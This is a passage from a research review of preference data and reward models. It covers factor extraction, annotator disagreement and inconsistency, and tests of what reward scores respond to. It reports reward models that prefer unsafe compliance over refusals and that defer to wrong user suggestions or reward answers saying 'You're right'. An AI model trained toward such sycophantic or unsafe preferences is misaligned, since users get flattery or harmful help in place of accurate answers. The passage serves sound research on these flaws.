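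The adaptation test is fairer, because it sets the weights from only five pairs per category. These are the average accuracies over five categories, such as humour and scientific rigour:

| Reward | Gemma embeddings | Llama embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| 100 random heads, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% |

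Much of the improvement with Gemma comes from adapting to the five pairs, which even random heads can do. The principal components score 5.2 points higher than the better random heads with Gemma, and 5.6 points higher with Llama. They are useful for building a personal reward, though they don't necessarily each represent a human preference.

The first component had the highest overall accuracy of any single head, which seems to contradict the length example. It probably did so well because both embeddings came from reward models, whose earlier training had already separated good answers from bad ones. The direction of greatest variance would then match preference because of the earlier labels, not because of PCA.

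Another comparison suggests that the amount of variance a dimension captures is a poor guide to its importance. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a pair, condense the reasons into named dimensions, and locate each dimension in an embedding. For language models' answers, 15 named dimensions captured 6.2% of the variance, while the best 15 principal components captured about 43%. They then asked about 900 people to choose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. Ten named dimensions captured about half as much variance as ten principal components, but predicted people's choices better for the dilemmas and about equally well for the films. They did not run this test on choices between chatbot answers.

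PCA forces its components to be at right angles, even if the directions that represent people's values are not. For the truthfulness and instruction-following scores in UltraFeedback, the components are the sum and the difference of the two scores, so neither component measures truthfulness alone. Sparse autoencoders, which describe an embedding using many rarely active features, don't require those features to be at right angles.

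Luo and colleagues named the heads last, matching them to attributes by benchmark score without inspecting them by hand. With Gemma, the same head scored highest on humour and tied for highest on user-friendliness. Either name would fit the scores, as would a broader one such as informality.

### Factors from disagreement between people

If many people judge the same pairs, their disagreements can help reveal factors. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arranged choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair. They approximated this table with a few shared base rewards and a set of weights for each person. Unlike PCA on embedding differences, this method depends directly on who chose what.

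One test of factor extraction used simulated users with known traits, such as a liking for short answers. GPT-4 read the answers that scored highest and lowest on each factor and proposed a name for the factor. Some names, including "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the users' traits. Real annotators' traits aren't known in advance, so the names can't be checked in the same way, and few datasets have enough people judging the same pairs.

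This approach has a stronger form of the rotation problem. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out that mixing the base rewards in any reversible way, and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate, leaves every prediction unchanged. A researcher can therefore choose a mixture that makes one base reward resemble "helpfulness" as much or as little as they like. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues interpret only quantities that don't depend on the mixture, such as the overall reward direction that people share.

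### Testing reliability and validity

A factor is *reliable* if it reappears in a new sample or with new raters. To test this, researchers can split the data in half, keeping all the pairs for a prompt together, and extract factors from each half. They match each factor with its closest counterpart, allowing for reversed signs, and check that the match is closer than it would be in shuffled data. When two components have nearly equal variances, different samples can yield different mixtures of the two, so researchers should compare the plane the components span instead of each direction. For HUMAINE, the equivalent test would repeat the factor analysis on separate halves of the participants.

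Rerunning an algorithm on the same data is a much weaker test than changing the data. Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared reward directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged 0.9999 when only the random starting point changed, but 0.86 when the split between training and test data changed.

Agreement within one set of ratings can also mislead. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a coefficient like Cronbach's alpha depends partly on the answers being scored, so a high value doesn't show that a language-model judge is good. Assessing the judge itself requires trusted labels or differently worded instructions.

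A factor is *valid* if it measures the concept it is named after, and a reliable factor may not be valid. Eldagla and colleagues asked two language models to write pairs of answers that differed in a single concept, such as repetition or formatting, and took the average embedding difference as the concept's direction. Within each model's texts, the directions from two halves of the pairs had similarities between 0.85 and 0.99. Between the two models, the average similarity was 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions pointed partly opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct. A researcher who used only one model's texts would have had a highly repeatable measure of repetition, but its sign would have depended on which model wrote them.

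To test whether a factor measures the property it is named for, several writers can edit answers so that only that property changes. The factor's score should move in the right direction each time and stay mostly unchanged after other edits. For example, a "truthfulness" score should rise when a writer corrects a false date, but not when the writer adds headings. If someone chose the name after reading the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, new raters can test it on fresh pairs. They see the name but not the scores, and say which answer has more of the property. If they pick the higher-scoring answer in only about half the pairs, the name is wrong, however reliably the factor reappears.

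## What annotators' choices express, and how stable it is

An extracted factor matters for reward modelling only if a preference about it is both measurable and expressed in the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, test these conditions separately. They first find how paired answers differ, without looking at annotators' choices, and then check which differences predict those choices.

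### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues write the probability of one row of preference data, with prompt x and answers A and B, as

P(x) × P(A, B | x) × P(choice | x, A, B).

The first two terms determine which preferences are *measurable*, and the third determines which are *expressed*.

Suppose one answer in each of 300 pairs contains emojis. If that answer wins 150 times, a preference about emojis is measurable, but the annotators' choices don't express one. If it wins 200 times, they do. In a dataset without emojis, such a preference is neither measurable nor expressed. A reward model might put no weight on emojis after training on either the evenly split dataset or the one without emojis, but only the evenly split data would support that weight.

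Developers can check which preferences a dataset's answers can reveal before they pay for any labels. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose annotators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values. These were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM can therefore reveal more about how people want a chatbot to handle the topic of abortion, and Community Alignment more about which advice they like.

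### From pairs of answers to named features

In the first of the method's three steps, an OpenAI model converts each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract B's embedding from A's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This small network represents each difference with 32 features, most of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the difference from them. On average, about four features are active (nonzero) per pair. Training keeps the 400 largest feature values in each batch of 100 pairs and sets the other 2,800 to zero, so one pair may have seven active features and another only one.

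A feature's value is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Autoencoders usually allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues found that this restriction produced two features for every concept, one for each answer. The number of features is partly a judgement call. On Community Alignment, 24 features were distinct and well described when the total was 32, compared with 72 when it was 128. Across the datasets, the larger number did not improve predictions of people's choices.

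In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and judges which answer fits the description better. The correlation between its judgements and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. The researchers keep a description if this correlation is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers used principal components instead. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description can pass while accounting for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average fidelity was 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading the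 underlying pairs.

The third step fits a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature value + c × difference in word count).

Controlling for word count keeps features that often occur in long answers from getting credit for their length. The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, which is answer A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when answer B has more. Since the order of the answers is random, a change of −31 percentage points means that an answer with the feature wins about 34.5% of comparisons with an equally long answer without it, not 19%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a score 0.64 lower.

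Each regression contains only one feature besides length, so two features that often occur together can both appear to explain the same preference. As a check, Movva and colleagues fitted the ten strongest features from each of five datasets together, and 47 of the 50 remained significant.

### How much of the choices the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. On five of the datasets, they compared the 32 features with a linear model on the full embeddings and with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method gives A a higher chance of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing gives 0.5.

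| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Compressing the embeddings into 32 features accounts for 0.031 of the remaining 0.094 gap, and the other 0.063 comes from information that a linear model can't get from these embeddings. A longer list of features from the same embeddings would therefore close at most about a third of the gap.

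The share behind this average also varies widely between datasets. The features capture 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Part of what they miss is how an answer relates to its prompt, because the features come from the answers alone. Adding interactions between prompt and answer to the full embeddings raised the HH-RLHF result from 0.647 to 0.674, which still leaves most of the gap.

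Movva and colleagues suggest that the rest may include whether an answer is correct for its prompt, which text embeddings are unlikely to capture. If so, a list of expressed preferences that omits correctness is not evidence that annotators ignored it. The list captures preferences about style, topic and willingness to answer better than preferences about truth.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred an answer, which provides a different check because the method never used these explanations. A language model judged whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. For example, one annotator chose a cycling route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the autoencoder had marked that pair for its use of lists.

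The 33.3% shows that many matches are loose, because it counts features that barely differed between the answers. The judge also ignored direction, so a feature about lists would match both "I liked the list" and "I disliked the list". The test supports the claim that the features concern things annotators noticed, but it doesn't check whether the estimated preferences have the right sign.

An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model instead of embeddings to read pairs and propose principles that explain the choices. With ten features per method on each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 sparse features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 proposed principles. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 sparse features and 21 principles were significant. The principles were broader, such as answering the question directly with specifics.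 They did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 principles remained significant compared with 4 sparse features, but they missed the strongest preference on LMArena.

### Refusals on LMArena

Refusing the user's request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature on the site. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature, they found that the refusing answer was usually right to refuse a toxic request, while the other often supplied unsafe content. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Avoiding sexual content lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and the effect was the same when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

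LMArena's users write their own prompts, so the person who votes on a refusal is usually the person who made the request. The votes may accurately record what those users wanted, but they don't show that people in general, or even LMArena's other users, would want a chatbot to comply with those requests.

### Sustainability in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Annotators seem to have rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the question. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. When another asked how to build a website, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. It seems less likely that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75% of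 them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning.

The way the dataset was made probably contributed. A model that has to write four answers with diverse values will sometimes bring up sustainability when nobody asked about it. If nearly all the mentions in the data are irrelevant, a dislike of sustainability can't be distinguished from a dislike of digressions, and a reward model could penalise the topic even when a user asks how to reduce a household's emissions.

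Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, because its size differed between political groups and between countries. If people objected only to digressions, there would be less reason to expect the effect to vary with their politics.

HH-RLHF presents a similar risk, because answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. Annotators may have wanted help where it was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty even when nobody knows the answer.

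### When the same feature changes sign

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets aren't directly comparable. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general descriptions and had a language model judge which answer in a pair fitted each description better, using 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature tested. A critical stance that emphasised harms made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment.

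These reversals don't necessarily mean that the annotators have opposite values. The same person might vote for a joke in a Reddit thread and against one in reply to a serious question about religion. The reversals are a practical problem for reward models because developers often train on several datasets at once.

Mixing preference datasets can hide strong preferences about refusals. In PKU-SafeRLHF, according to the full feature tables in the preprint *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), answers that fulfilled a harmful request had a 34-point lower win rate. The refusing answer therefore won about 67% of such comparisons at equal length, against about 34.5% on LMArena. Pooling equal numbers of these pairs gives refusals a win rate of 51%, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish the sources would learn almost no preference about refusals, although the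 two groups of annotators had strong and opposite ones. A reward model that could distinguish them by the style of the prompts might reward refusals for one kind of user and compliance for another.

### Flipping 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal pairs affect a reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the LMArena choices and measured its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it consistently preferred unsafe answers. They then took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the benchmark's other parts, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

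The two LMArena releases in the study contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a very small share of the labels had a large effect. This is stronger evidence than the regressions because the researchers changed the labels and observed the result. It shows that these choices led the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. But the new model still chose the wrong answer more than half the time, and the researchers did not train a policy on it.

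Flipping these labels also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, apparently because users had been marking it down for refusing. A gain of that size would turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning.

Flipping a label replaces the annotator's judgement with the developer's. This is easy to defend when the annotator chose a dangerous answer, but harder when some annotators may have meant their choice, as with the preference against sustainability.

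### Lists, paragraphs and differences between people

An average preference can include annotators who want opposite things. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each annotator's weight on each feature. They assumed that each feature's weights are normally distributed across annotators, and estimated the mean and standard deviation.

| Feature | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Annotators with the opposite sign |
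|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | about 18% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | about 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | about 4% |

The paper gives the first figure in the last column, and the other two follow from the same normal distribution. Annotators disagreed most about prose versus lists. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the prose feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by 0.69 for the average annotator, by 1.05 for an annotator whose liking for prose is one standard deviation above the mean, and by 0.45 for one whose liking is one standard deviation below. A reward model with a single weight for this feature would give all three people more lists.

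The ranking of features by disagreement is fairly reproducible. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and repeated the estimates, the rankings correlated at 0.77 across 31 features. This test measures consistency across the group and gives little evidence of whether any one annotator is consistent.

In a second experiment, Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of an annotator's conversations to adjust only the weight on prose, then predicted the same person's remaining choices. AUC improved by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain, so at least some of a person's taste for lists or paragraphs carries over between conversations.

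Most preference datasets can't support even this test. If annotators split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or everyone may be choosing at random. One vote per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person judged the pair twice, everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, but only about half would in the second.

### Are some preferences made up on the spot?

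Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data has the same problem. They distinguish *non-attitudes*, where the annotator has no preference to report, from *constructed preferences*, which the annotator puts together during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. They distinguish both from genuine preferences and from failures of the task itself, such as misreading an answer.

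The evidence comes from people who rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, one annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The first case looks like a non-attitude, since a greeting gives people little to have a view on. The second annotator may have found the answer balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

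In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical PRISM items, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 inconsistent cases whose content was exactly identical, and judged 25 (57%) to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases they classified, not to PRISM's ratings as a whole.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

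Random choices would weaken a reward model's weights without changing their signs. If one answer's true reward is one point higher than another's, annotators choose it 73% of the time. If 40% of annotators choose at random, that share falls to 64%, and the estimated difference falls to 0.57 points. If choices are equally random on every dimension, all the weights shrink together. But if annotators have firm views about formatting and vague ones about political neutrality, the reward model will give neutrality too little weight relative to formatting, however many comparisons it is trained on.

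Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that inconsistency isn't purely random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the scale, because someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

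It is unclear how far these results apply to pairwise comparisons, because both datasets use scores from 0 to 100. A person whose scores drift by 20 points might still choose the same answer every time they see two side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than answering an abstract question, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences. They also agree that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference for A.

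Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to fully explain it. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance. Nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. An easy first step would be to show annotators a small set of pairs twice, on different days and with the answers in a different order.

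### A proposed audit of rater state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another reason one person's choices might change. Annotators who spend weeks reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. This is still a hypothesis, since the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and there is no direct evidence yet that strain has altered preference annotators' choices.

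If such a shift exists, averaging over more people wouldn't remove it. Suppose annotators make 20% of their comparisons under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the more validating answer by 15 percentage points. Their choices between two otherwise evenly matched answers would then split 53–47, giving the validating answer a reward 0.12 points higher. Under the ideal-policy formula with a weak KL penalty of 0.1, that difference more than triples the odds of the validating answer.

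Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure precisely. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and choices within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation for preference annotation.

The most direct test would follow individual annotators and check whether their preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing prompts. Only companies with detailed annotation records can do this. For outsiders, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving models 200 prompts, including neutral ones and ones about grief and loneliness, and measuring how quickly and strongly the replies validate the user. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model. Such an audit could detect an unusual pattern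 of validation, but it couldn't establish that annotators' strain was the cause, because deliberate design choices or other training data could produce the same pattern.

### Correlations, and features that may not return

Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with annotators' choices and may not cause them. Controlling for length rules out one alternative explanation, but others remain. For example, answers with headings and lists gained 19 points on LMArena, but they could have won partly because stronger models use more formatting. Only a test that changes the formatting of answers and keeps their content could settle this. Whether a feature causes the choices matters less for predicting what a reward model might learn, because the model can learn any feature that predicts the choices, whether or not people cared about it.

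A retrained autoencoder may also find different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal activations of language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if it had a one-to-one match in the 500-million-token version and pointed in nearly the same direction as that match. For one common design, the share recovered rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet even the autoencoders trained on the least data reconstructed the activations almost as well as those trained on the most. Good reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that individual features would reappear.

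Looser matching can hide the problem. At 5 million tokens, two-thirds of the features had a recognisable counterpart, but some counterparts had quite different meanings. In one case, a feature for medical topics such as cancer matched a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

Those autoencoders had at least 16,000 features, and one with 32 may well be more stable. Movva and colleagues retrained theirs on HH-RLHF with a different random seed, and separately with a different embedding model. They matched features by the similarity of their descriptions and concluded that most had a close counterpart. Several of the published matches are convincing, such as two descriptions of asking for clarification instead of giving advice. Others are less convincing, such as the match between a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude actions and one about brief answers without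 specific details. The first concerns safety and the second effort, so a developer would respond to them differently.

Earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues summarise suggests that unstable features tend to carry little predictive information, and that groups of them span a similar space each time, even when the individual features change. If this holds for preference data, the total predictive power of the 32 features should be more stable than the effect of any one of them. Before relabelling data or reporting that annotators dislike something, researchers could run the split-half reliability test on the autoencoder's features. They could also check that each feature's effect on the choices has the same sign and a similar size in both halves.

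## What a reward model's score responds to

A trained reward model may ignore a preference that annotators expressed, or respond to a property that no annotator cared about, so researchers have to examine the model itself to find out what affects its score. A dimension is encoded only if the score changes when that dimension alone changes. Researchers who report that a model has "learned" or "captured" a dimension may mean this, or they may mean only that the score correlates with the dimension or that a classifier can read it from the model's internal state.

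### Readable, correlated and encoded

Suppose a tiny reward model turns each answer into two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and its scoring layer computes

score = 1 × correctness + 0 × length.

A classifier can predict an answer's length perfectly from this internal state. If correctness has a correlation of 0.6 with length in the test set, the score does too. But padding an answer doesn't change its score, so a policy would gain nothing from padding.

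Real reward models can hold far more information that the score doesn't use. A linear scoring layer on 4,096 features responds to a single direction, so the internal state can change in 4,095 other independent directions without affecting the score. Reward models also start out as language models, which must represent tone, topic and style to predict text. Much of this information can remain after preference training, even if the score doesn't depend on it.

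### Reading six dimensions from the internal state

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench to test what a classifier can read from a reward model about an answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took answers already rated on these dimensions and merged the ratings into two classes, such as correct and incorrect, or into three for a harder version. They ran each answer through a reward model and took the model's internal state at the last token, just before the scoring layer. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the class from that state, leaving the reward model unchanged, and measured the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 new answers per dimension.

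The table compares a Llama chat model with GPM, a reward model built on it, using two classes per dimension.

| Dimension | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPM reward model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 10.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 4.8 |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 3.2 |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 2.9 |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 2.0 |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 3.1 |

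The average difference is only 4.4 points. If the baseline is the ordinary chat model, most of what the classifier can detect was present before reward-model training. The paper is unclear about whether that is the baseline, because in one place it describes its baselines as also preference-trained.

No reward model did well on every dimension. With three classes, GPM reached 87.3% accuracy on harmlessness but only 51.5% on correctness. High accuracy also may not show that a reward model encodes a dimension. Five reward models of different sizes and origins all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if their classifiers put every answer in the same class and that class made up 90.9% of the test set.

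Huo and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on MRMBench predicts the quality of a policy trained with it. They trained ten reward models, using five amounts of preference data and two base models, and ran PPO with each from the same starting policy. On every dimension, classifier accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy.

The benchmark could therefore help a developer choose between reward models of this kind. But these ten models differed in the amount of data and the size of the base model, and increasing either probably improves both the internal state and the score. The correlation doesn't show that policies improved because the score depended on the information the classifier read.

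A second method in the paper has a similar problem. For each dimension, it clusters the reward model's internal states for rated answers, then measures how close a new answer is to the cluster centres. Huo and colleagues interpret a short distance as evidence that the reward relies on that dimension, but the calculation doesn't use the scoring layer's weights. The distance may still help identify answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Leaving out answers far from every centre during PPO gave a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% for leaving out the same number at random.

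### Features inside the reward model

Looking at what feeds directly into the score seems a better way to find out what the score responds to. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the scoring layer multiplies the final total by its weights. The score therefore splits exactly into a contribution from each part of the network. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares these contributions with the changes in score caused by an intervention on about 695 pairs of answers. The intervention replaces one part's output for one answer with that part's output for the other, then reruns the rest of the network.

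The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, so the parts with the largest direct contributions were not generally the ones whose replacement changed the score most. Later layers depend on earlier ones, so a part with a small direct contribution can have a large indirect effect. Other parts can also compensate when one is replaced.

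Sparse autoencoders allow more specific interventions. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied them to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. One feature was active when an answer contained "I don't know". Removing it raised the score of one human-chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the score of the rejected answer, where the feature was inactive. Other features lowered the score of answers that contained web addresses or raised the score of answers that told the user "You're right".

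These interventions changed the score, so they are much better evidence than a successful readout, but they accounted for only part of each effect. For example, an answer conceding that the user was right still scored too high after the researcher removed three related features. The tests also used short prompts, and the same features may matter less in long conversations.

The penalty for web addresses plausibly comes from the training data. A reader of the post counted 940 training pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer, and 199 in which it appeared only in the chosen one. A reward model can fit 83% of these pairs by penalising every link, although a link may be what the user needs.

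*SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a similar way and uses them to decide which training data to corrupt or clean. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. In the version based on Llama 3 8B, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer. Changing one feature's weight changes the score by a known amount, and only for answers in which that feature is active.

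The design shows exactly how much each feature contributes to the score, but someone still has to work out what the feature represents. GPT-4o's description of one feature covers programming, scientific calculations and stories with a technical theme. A developer who increased that feature's weight would not know which of these the change would favour most.

### Which properties go with a high score

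The simplest analysis compares scores with properties of the text and needs no access to the network. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after training on the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark which of 19 features each answer had, then fitted a regression that predicts the score from these features, with a separate constant for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its *feature imprint*, estimates how many more points an answer with the feature scores than an answer without it, if the prompt and the other 18 features are the same.

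Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Scores after training ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so harmlessness was associated with a substantial difference in score. But the regression controls only for the features that GPT-4 labelled, so training may have changed how the model scores either harmlessness itself or an unlabelled feature correlated with it.

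Revel and colleagues also measured how often the reward model agreed with the annotators on its own training dataset. It scored the chosen answer higher in 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. Revel and colleagues call the other 26% *alignment resistance*. In 18% of all pairs, the model scored the rejected answer higher both before and after training. In the remaining 8%, it agreed with the annotators before training but not after.

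Some of this resistance may come from doubtful labels. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the annotators in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The annotators may have mislabelled those pairs, or GPT-4 and the reward model may share a bias.

In another test, a different language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a new tone while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. This test is closer to a controlled experiment than the regression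 is, but rewriting a whole answer can change other properties too.

### Changing one property at a time

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran more targeted tests on five reward models. Three were from the Skywork V2 family, including the model then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. The other two were a model from the research institute AllenAI and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa.

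One test of length used generated solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. A language model expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table gives the share of problems in which the correct solution scored higher than the same incorrect one, before and after expansion.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
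|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did not reliably score correct solutions above incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually did when the correct solution was much longer, so its apparent accuracy on longer solutions came from a preference for length. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the usual preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this may have created the opposite bias. Some of the drop could instead come from new explanations in the expanded solutions, which may be unclear or wrong.

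On RewardBench 2, the same four newer models' scores correlate positively with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), which on its own would give the opposite impression. Longer answers may be better on that benchmark, or these models may treat length differently in mathematics than elsewhere. In either case, the correlation doesn't mean that adding words to a correct solution will raise its score.

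The next two tests changed much less text. In one, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. In the other, they added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
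|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 31% | 89% |

Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher only 0.7% of the time, even though admitting uncertainty is more helpful in that case. Annotators' dislike of uncertainty could cause this penalty, but these tests don't link it to particular labels.

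All five reward models often picked a wrong answer when the user suggested it, from 24% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa's result partly reflects unstable scores. It picked the correct answer to every one of these questions when the user made no suggestion, but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer, so some of its original correct picks were probably due to chance. The newer models usually picked correct answers that the user suggested, so their picking of wrong ones is clearer evidence of deference.

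The order of the options in a question also affected the scores, though it doesn't change which option is right. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models generally favoured the first. The effect varied widely between datasets, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it disappeared on one.

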